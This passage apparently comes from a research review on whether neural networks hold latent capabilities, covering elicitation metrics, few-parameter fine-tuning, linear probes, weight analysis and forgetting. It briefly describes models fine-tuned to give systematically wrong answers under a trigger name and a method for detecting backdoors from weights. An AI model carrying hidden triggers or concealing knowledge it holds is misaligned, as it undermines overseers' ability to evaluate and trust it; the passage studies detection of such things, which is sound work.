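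EDL = sum over training examples of (loss before training on the example − final model's test loss)

The test loss is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind, so memorising the training answers doesn't count towards EDL. If the answers are random, EDL should be zero on average, because they don't help to predict new ones. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels in real training data.

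They also prove that EDL cannot be negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to raise the model's loss on new questions. Before the model trains on a question, its expected loss on that question is the same as on any other new question. Under the condition above, the final model's expected loss on new questions is no higher, so every term in the sum is zero or more on average. The condition can fail if the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is too large, or if training continues until the model overfits. A clearly negative EDL is therefore a sign that training has made the model's predictions worse.

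### Same start, same finish

Suppose two models train on 19 four-choice questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2.0 bits, and finish with a test loss of 0.2 bits.

| Model | Losses on the 19 questions | Sum of losses | 19 × final loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.3, then 0.2 throughout | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 bits |
| B | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and so on down to 0.2 | 20.9 | 3.8 | 17.1 bits |

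Model A reached its best performance after little more than one answer, while Model B improved a little with every question. This suggests that fine-tuning elicited a capability Model A already had but taught it to Model B. Comparing their scores before and after training would not have shown this difference.

A single answer can be enough if the model only has to choose between things it can already do. Imagine that a model gives equal weight to eight possible rules for a task, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to the first question. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 1/8, so seeing that answer supplies 3 bits and leaves one rule. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average, but a surprising one can carry more. (Donoway and colleagues suggest that even the average can exceed the label's own entropy, which is mathematically impossible.)

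One EDL figure from a small training set may still mislead, so they also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In their simplest picture of teaching, a task consists of separate topics, and a model learns a topic as soon as it sees one example. Suppose there are ten equally common topics, with a loss of 2.0 bits on an unfamiliar topic and 0.2 on a familiar one. After n examples, the chance that a given topic has not come up is q = 0.9ⁿ, and the expected EDL is

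1.8 × (10(1 − q) − nq)

Here 10(1 − q) is the expected number of topics seen so far, each of which required 1.8 extra bits when it first appeared. The term nq subtracts the loss that remains because some topics are still unfamiliar.

| Training examples | Model A, total EDL | Model A, per example | Ten-topic task, total EDL | Ten-topic task, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
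| 20 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 11.4 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 18.0 | 0.18 |

With five training examples, the two cases look almost the same. As the number of examples grows, EDL per example falls steadily for model A but rises before falling for the ten-topic task. Donoway and colleagues treat a steady fall as a sign of elicitation and an initial rise as a sign of teaching. An evaluator who measured only at 20 and 100 examples would see a fall in both cases, so the measurements have to start with very small training sets.

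### Experiments that control for prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applies EDL to several families of language models on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports the two patterns and finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example elicited much of a model's best performance.

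This would be circular if researchers used the EDL to decide which skills were latent. Donoway and colleagues avoid the problem with a controlled experiment. They report that when they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, a task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference. Knowledge that a model picked up incidentally during ordinary training might be harder to reach than a skill that researchers taught on purpose, so eliciting it could look more like teaching.

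Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The solutions alone therefore do not explain the improvement. The largest model may have had more latent skill, but larger models may also learn more from each example.

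A third approach is to leave correct answers out of the training data. The 2026 LessWrong post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* fine-tuned models on their own predicted labels, after making the labels for each problem consistent with one another. This worked almost as well as training on correct labels for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, but not for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Making the labels consistent adds only a little outside information, so most of what the models needed for GSM8K and Alpaca must have been in their weights already.

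### Answer formats, simple rules and learning rates

If a model fails a test only because it answers in the wrong format, a few training examples can raise its score without teaching it anything about the subject. EDL alone does not separate format from subject knowledge, because it includes every bit that improves prediction. If learning the format added 3 bits, model A's total would rise from 1.9 to 4.9 bits. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on the answer alone, or teaching the format before measurement begins.

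Simple rules are also a problem, because a few bits may be enough to teach one from scratch. Four yes/no answers specify everything a two-input unit does, so training could turn the unit with weights 0 and 0 into an AND unit using about four bits, yet nobody would say that AND was latent in it. A language model could likewise learn to answer "B" to every question about birds from a handful of examples. A low EDL shows that the model had little left to learn, but it is evidence of a latent capability only if the task would take far more bits to learn from scratch.

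A high EDL may come from the training procedure. Model B may have improved slowly because it had a lot to learn or because its learning rate was too low. Donoway and colleagues show that changing only the learning rate can change the same starting model's EDL on the same data, so they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models. Even then, the EDL does not show how many bits a model needed, because another procedure might have used fewer. This weakens a high EDL as evidence that fine-tuning taught the capability.

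### Training only a few parameters

Researchers can also limit how much fine-tuning can teach a model by training very few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of them closed 95 per cent of the gap.

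Such a small number of parameters cannot hold much information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits, or 25 characters of plain text. The estimate is only a rough guide here because it comes from whole networks that learned facts, but it seems very unlikely that a broad skill could fit in so little space. Most of the skill must have come from the weights that stayed fixed.

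*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning selects among things a model can already do. Its evidence includes a small add-on, with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the model, that matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning. But the absolute number of parameters matters more than the percentage, and 0.3 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 21 million parameters, which could hold a lot of information. The add-on needed only 100 training problems, which is stronger evidence, but it learned by copying the probabilities of the model trained by reinforcement learning, and these contain much more information than 100 answers.

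Training a small part of a network can also teach it a new skill. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes a language model that performed at about chance level on Textual MNIST, a new task that presents images of digits as text. The model learned the task when researchers trained only a random subset of its weights. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that training a random subset works surprisingly well with a larger learning rate than people would expect. Someone who used an ordinary rate might see the training fail and wrongly conclude that the model had no latent skill.

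Kane and colleagues found another reason for caution when they applied their limited fine-tuning to Gemma 3, a model from Google. Gemma needed at least 25 per cent of the trainable parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, far more than it needed to learn to express distress, which it already tended to do in long conversations. But Gemma could presumably write Greek before the fine-tuning, so the extra parameters seem to have been necessary to change when it does so. A model may therefore need many trainable parameters even to learn to use a skill it already has but doesn't tend to use.

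The training method also makes a large difference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K using 13 numbers that adjust directions already prominent in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent, while imitation of worked solutions raised it only to 83. The researchers suggest that imitation wastes space because the model must store irrelevant details of each solution, whereas a reward indicates only whether an answer was right. An evaluator who tried only imitation would have underestimated the model's latent skill.

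Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, so this looks like a clear case of elicitation. It is less clear what was elicited, because elsewhere in the paper the same model scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, under a different test set-up. Much of the rise from 76 per cent may therefore have come from the answer format. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have met similar problems in their original training, which would help to explain why fine-tuning had so little to add.

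### Facts that a model half knows

Single facts are easier to track than skills. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term and counted the fact as latent knowledge if at least one was correct. The full list has 18,961 terms, so 50 random guesses among their codes would include the right one about 0.3 per cent of the time.

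The model then made 20 passes through the training data. Facts with latent knowledge took 2.9 passes on average to learn, and the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the facts with latent knowledge and 69.7 per cent of the rest. (The paper's discussion section gives these figures as 100 and 60 per cent.) Among the facts with latent knowledge, those that the model had got right in at least 10 per cent of samples took 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for those it had got right less often.

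Some of this difference could arise because latent facts concern better-known terms, but latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature. The model also learned most of the facts for which 50 samples had given no sign of prior knowledge, and fine-tuning probably taught it many of these rather than eliciting them.

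In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 400 codes for gene terms and tested it on others. Of 379 left-out codes that the model had originally got wrong, it got 22 right at some point during training, mostly among the 40 or so for which it had latent knowledge. The codes are largely arbitrary, so learning some gives little help with the rest, and the model must already have had most of what it needed to get these 22 right. This makes left-out facts a cleaner test of elicitation than learning speed, although the count included answers that were correct only briefly.

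If the model gets a code right once in 50 attempts, it has stored something about the code but does not reliably produce it. Fine-tuning on that code uses what the model has stored and adds to it, so it partly reveals the capability and partly teaches it.

### How many bits count as teaching?

The distinction may then be one of degree. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They compare this with the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use a model's weights. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

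information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with it

This deals with the problem of simple rules. The AND function takes a very short program to compute with or without a model, so no model can contain much information about it. If a difficult task takes only a short program once a model is available, the model must supply most of the solution.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. Their programs contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of a small add-on. They did not count standard software libraries towards a program's length. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model on GSM8K to 72.2 per cent. The three models they tested had scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without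 these programs.

As a control, they tried the same methods on a smaller Olmo3 model with random weights. The best result on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent, against 67.6 per cent for the trained version, so the programs contributed little without the trained weights. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the random model reached 26.6 per cent and the trained one 68.5 per cent. Simple tricks must be enough for part of that test, so success on that part is weak evidence of what a model had stored.

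Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled program length at which elicitation ends and teaching begins. The answer also depends on how accurate the model has to be. The large Olmo3 model needed a program of 4,358 bits to reach 72.2 per cent, but the program that took it to 78.4 per cent was about 1.2 million bits long, and much longer ones barely improved on that. One could reasonably call the skill latent if the threshold were 70 per cent accuracy, but not if it were 90 per cent, which no program they found reached.

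Training can change how many bits a model needs to show a skill. When the smaller Olmo3 model had only learned to predict text, it needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After its developers trained it further to follow instructions and solve problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to its score. The later training included GSM8K problems, so it may have taught some of the skill as well as making it easier to reach.

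All these lengths are upper limits, since someone may yet find a shorter program.

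## Can a capability be detected inside a network without being performed?

Most of the evidence so far has come from what networks output, but researchers can also look inside them. They can record a network's activations while it processes an input and check whether these contain the information a task requires, even if the network never does the task. They can also analyse its weights, which requires no input and would work on an idle network.

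### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a bias, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose there are two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a bias of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.82

Real probes take in thousands of activations. To find out whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, researchers would typically follow these steps:

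1. Collect statements that they already know to be true or false, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the model on each statement without changing its weights, and record the activations of every layer at the last token.
3. Fit a separate probe to each layer by adjusting the probe's weights until its probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible.
4. Choose the layer whose probe does best on the validation set.
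5. Measure that probe's accuracy on the test set.

The model has to process every statement without ever having to judge one. Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes of this general kind to look for mirages.

### Probes that disagree with the model's answers

The first step assumes that someone knows the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoided this by using the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and recorded the activations. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, while keeping this sum small:

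(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term penalises contradictions and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models, this probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. However, the method sorts answers into two groups without establishing which group is "true", and the researchers used the correct labels to choose the assignment that matched better.

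In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested probes on models they had trained to make mistakes. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum in prompts containing Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

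The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a false one. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75 per cent when it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The probes could therefore often detect the correct answer when the model gave a different one.

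Burns and colleagues' method recovered 54 per cent in the harder test when it trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when it trained on prompts of both kinds without anyone selecting the truthful ones. Much of its success in this test seems to have depended on choosing suitable examples.

### Probing for what a request requires

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed for three properties of requests a user might make to an AI assistant: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. A request to find this month's utility bills and pay the largest one first has all three. There are eight possible combinations, so random guessing would get all three properties right 12.5 per cent of the time.

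The researchers trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on another 920, using activations recorded before the model wrote anything. They also gave each of the four models a description of the scheme and four examples, and asked it to classify the requests in words. For a third comparison, they trained classifiers on only the text of the requests.

| Model | Probe | Best text-only classifier | Model's own classification |
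|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

Choo and colleagues emphasise the gap between the probes and the models' own classifications, which is 26 points for Llama. But the text-only classifier also did much better than the models. It had learned the labelling scheme from 1,600 examples, including conventions such as treating "find a hotel" as a request that changes nothing, even if the user might later book one. Much of the 26-point gap could therefore come from the probe's extra training. The 8-point difference between Llama's probe and the text-only classifier is a better measure of what the activations add.

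A test with misleading wording gives stronger evidence. One request asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists but also states the number, so answering it requires no outside information. Llama's probe got all three properties right on 60.5 per cent of 220 such requests, compared with 38.6 per cent for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore contained information that these classifiers could not get from the wording, though the probe's accuracy had also fallen by about a third.

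### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

Individual facts are harder for a probe to learn from its training examples, since knowing who wrote one book does not reveal who wrote another. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

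Gekhman and colleagues measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. A score could come from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It could also come from a probe that reads the model's activations while it processes the question and answer together. If the probe ranks answers better than any of the output scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

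One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

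On average, the probe's score was 40 per cent higher than the best output score. The difference was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, where prompting the model to check an answer revealed much of the same knowledge. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases, the researchers had to supply the correct answer before the probe could pick it out, so the result concerns recognition, not recall. This limits its practical use. The models' ordinary answers were correct 21.2 per cent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 per cent, and adding the correct answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32.0 per cent.

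### Has the probe learned the task?

A probe trained on labelled examples might do part of the task itself. Suppose a network's activations encode only the numbers 23 and 34. A probe powerful enough to learn addition could output 57, even though the network never added them. As in Lewis's analysis, the test must not supply what the object lacks, so researchers need a way to measure how much of the task the probe does itself.

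Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that the network cannot have learned. Their main task was labelling words by part of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as

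accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest is nearly as accurate on arbitrary labels, which it can memorise. This is a good reason to use small probes. Even the linear probe got 71.2 per cent on the arbitrary labels, though, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a control.

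A control rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes could have succeeded by detecting an activation's position in the chain of reasoning. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes still exceeded the control probes' AUROC by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

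### Does the network use the information?

Even a probe that passes these controls may detect information that does not affect the network's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes distinguished past from present in new sentences with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were about as accurate on networks trained with both tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with.

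Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by removing it and measuring the effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's activations, removed everything the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random components.

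| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's final prediction step evidently depends on information about parts of speech. It does not appear to use information about where phrases start, which was also easy to read from the network (always choosing the more common label would score 59 per cent). Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information about phrase starts in an earlier layer.

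A probe and a network can also get the same answer from different parts of the activations. Suppose one activation is s + n, where s is the relevant information and n is noise, and a second activation is n alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves s. If the network uses only the first activation, deleting the second leaves noise in the probe's reading but does not change the network's answer.

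In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a partial separation between what a probe can detect in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and what the model uses to answer. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and compared those that mattered most to a truth probe with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Only about 12 per cent of the top features were the same. In repeated tests with equal-sized sets, removing shared features changed 10.5 per cent of the model's answers, removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 5.9 per cent, and removing random features changed 1.0 per cent. Removing larger sets of shared features changed up to 27 per cent of answers.

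In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models about imaginary situations that contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a probe found the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the model's own yes-or-no answers were right at most 52.5 per cent of the time. The researchers trained the probe only on questions that agreed with common sense, so it could not have learned the unusual answers directly.

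In one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers removed the component of the activations that best separated opposite answers. This eliminated 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for pairs of questions with opposite answers, so the model was using that component. However, changing the component's value did not reliably change the final answer. The researchers also replaced a layer's entire activations at the last token with activations from similar questions that agreed with common sense, which corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers. The replacements may have carried over those questions' answers, so this test does not show that the model could have used the information in its original activations.

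### Reading a rule from the weights

The AND unit was easy to read because it worked alone. When several units contribute to an output, the rule may not be visible in any of them, and steps such as all-or-nothing firing make it hard to combine their weights into one description. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a type of layer that avoids this difficulty. Each unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. The combined effect of any number of these units on an output can be written as a table showing how much each pair of inputs contributes.

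For example, suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two units. One unit squares x₁ + x₂ and the other squares x₁ − x₂. The output is

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Neither unit computes AND, since both produce 1 when the input is (1,0). But multiplying out the brackets gives a simple table:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ − ¼ = 0 | ¼ + ¼ = ½ |
| x₂ | ¼ + ¼ = ½ | ¼ − ¼ = 0 |

The zeros mean that neither input contributes anything by itself. The two halves add up to 1 when both inputs are on, so we can tell without running the network that its output is x₁ × x₂, which is AND.

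For larger tables, Pearce and colleagues use eigendecomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, to find the few input patterns that matter most. In one test, they trained an image classifier to say "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The weights alone revealed one dominant pattern, which matched the target image. They also found something like an AND rule in a six-layer language model. When a negation such as "not" and a feature that makes negative words more likely are both present, positive words such as "good" become more likely. They acknowledge choosing this example because it was clear.

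This approach becomes much harder as networks get deeper. One bilinear layer combines inputs in pairs, but two in a row can combine them in groups of four. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 500,000 possible pairs and about 42 billion possible groups of four. For deep models, Pearce and colleagues therefore analyse one layer at a time, using features they found by running the model on data, so they are no longer using the weights alone. Most large language models also use other kinds of layer, to which the method does not directly apply.

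### Larger networks and newer methods

Another approach is to train a language model to read a network's weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) gave such a model the weights of tiny transformers, each with about 2,000 parameters, and asked it to predict their outputs for given inputs. It was right 99 per cent of the time when ordinary code handled some of the steps. But predicting an output step by step is another way of running the network.

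Kabra and colleagues' other experiment examined networks' weights without running the networks on any input. They trained a language model to answer questions about unusual features of a network's weights, then used its answers to look for backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger. Its training included no backdoored networks, yet it achieved an AUROC of 0.81 across four types of backdoor. This would be valuable when nobody can find the trigger by testing. However, when set to catch 94 per cent of the simplest backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks. The researchers say that it detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism, and that reading all of a network's weights this way becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

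In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts. They chose the parts so that, for any given input, removing all but a few barely changes the output. They understood some of the parts well enough to change by hand how the model predicts words about emotion. But their method finds the parts by running the model on text, so it could miss a rule that the model never uses on that text.

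Developers can also train models to be easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies language models whose training forces most of their weights to zero. It tests an explanation of a remaining weight by removing that weight. If the explanation is right, the removal should harm performance only on the inputs where the weight is supposed to matter. This kind of training does not help with models already trained in the usual way. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues analysed is more typical, but about 100 times smaller than the models in most of the recent probe studies, which are themselves small by current standards.

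### Information and capability

A probe's success is evidence that a network has stored information only if the input does not already contain it. The requests in Choo and colleagues' study contain most of what determines their labels, so the probes mainly show that the models turn this information into a form that is easy to read. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the input includes a possible answer but usually gives no sign of whether it is right, so that information must come largely from the model's weights.

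A probe can read the correct answer from a network's activations long before the network can do the task. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six language models at eight points in training. From the first point, after 1,000 steps, probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The largest model's own answer scores started near chance, at 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the end. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe used had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made the answers worse in four and better in one, which could easily be luck. At 1,000 steps, the probe's accuracy was therefore good evidence that the activations contained the answer, but not that the model could give it.

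If removing information changes a network's answers, the network can use that information, but possibly only for one purpose. BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, but it may not be able to label the parts of speech in a sentence when asked. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, labeling would be a separate capability, and showing that BERT has it would require a prompt that leads BERT to produce good labels.

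A complete reading of the weights can establish a capability without such a prompt. The table for the two-unit network gives its output for every possible input, so it proves that the network can compute AND even if nobody runs the network. No one has a comparable description of a large language model. Researchers can identify some of a large model's mechanisms, but a mechanism may be only one part of a skill, like the component that formed in OLMo-2 before the model could continue repeated sequences. Probes and weight analysis can suggest which capabilities to look for in these models, but confirming one still requires getting the model to perform it.

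## Does a skill survive further training without its data, or training meant to erase it?

Developers often train a network further on data that leave out an old skill, either to add a new skill or to remove something the network has learned. The old skill may then disappear from the network's outputs, but the network may still store most of what the skill requires, as the AND unit did after training lowered its bias.

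### How new training damages old skills

For example, a unit that outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs might have learned to output 1 for the input (1,0), and both weights happen to be 1. A new task requires an output of 0 for the input (1,1), but the unit outputs 2. Ordinary training divides the correction in proportion to the inputs, so it lowers both weights by 1.

| Task | Weights 1 and 1 (before) | Weights 0 and 0 (after) | Weights 1 and −1 |
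|---|---|---|---|
| Old: (1,0) should give 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New: (1,1) should give 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The update solves the new task but ruins the old one, because both tasks use the first weight and nothing in the new example indicated that it mattered for anything else. Weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and training would have approached them if it had alternated between the two examples.

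Researchers call the sudden and severe loss of an old skill during new training catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that drew attention to the problem. They taught a small network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, then the 17 that add two. Correct answers to the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by 15. French attributes the problem to the single set of shared weights that also gives networks their ability to generalise.

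Small transformers behave the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained one with 2 million parameters to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add modulo 1,000. Each new task destroyed its accuracy on the earlier ones. When they repeated the experiment, they saved a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the old tasks, and mixed those examples into the training. This eliminated the forgetting, which shows that one set of weights could perform all four tasks, just as weights of 1 and −1 could perform both of the unit's tasks.

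### Relearning part of what was lost

If a network relearns something faster than it learned it the first time, some of the original learning has probably survived. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed this measure for human memory in the nineteenth century, and it is known as savings:

savings = 1 − (effort to relearn ÷ effort to learn the first time)

A network that needed 100 passes through the data to learn a task and 20 to relearn it has savings of 80 per cent. French reports that Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg often found large savings in networks that seemed to have forgotten everything. Later researchers found deeper forgetting in some cases.

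Relearning speed is hard to interpret because the retraining supplies the forgotten answers. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, avoided this problem by retraining a network on some of the old material and testing it on the rest. Their network learned 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns in 1,300 passes, then learned five new pairs, which interfered with the old ones. When they retrained it on half of the original pairs, its performance on the other half at first improved almost as much as on the retrained half. The same happened with the other 90 pairs when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairs were random, the network could not have inferred the other 90 from those ten.

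Hinton and Plaut explain that each pair depends on many connections, so retraining on some pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. For example, suppose the two-weight unit has learned both of its tasks, with weights of 1 and −1, and training on something else then lowers each weight by 0.5. It now outputs 0.5 for (1,0) and −1 for (1,1), instead of 1 and 0. Retraining on (1,0) alone raises the first weight back to 1. This changes the output for (1,1) to −0.5, which halves its error without any retraining on that input.

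Whether retraining on one input helps another depends on how the interference moved the weights. If it had lowered the first weight by 0.5 but raised the second by 1, retraining on (1,0) would have doubled the error on (1,1). For these two inputs, a little retraining on one helps the other in three-quarters of the directions in which interference could move the weights. Hinton and Plaut show that the benefit comes from overlap between the inputs. In large networks whose input values average zero, random inputs hardly overlap, so retraining on one input-output pair does little for another.

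### Do internal representations forget less?

A network's accuracy can collapse because its output layer no longer fits the layers below. For example, shuffling the activations that feed into the output layer would ruin the answers without losing any information. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) therefore trained image classifiers on a series of tasks and measured forgetting in two ways. They tested the network's own accuracy on the first task, and they trained a new linear probe on its activations using the first task's data.

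| Experiment | Accuracy just after learning task 1 | Accuracy after the later tasks | New probe after the later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | about 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |
| Ten tasks | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Ten tasks, wider network | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Ten tasks, one pass over the data | 18.6% | 12.2% | 39.8% |

In the two-task experiment, the network's accuracy fell by about 22 points, but the probe's fell by only 5.7 points, from 85.8 per cent. Most of that loss was in the top layers. The wider network seems to have kept more information about the first task than the narrower one, although the two networks' own accuracies were almost the same.

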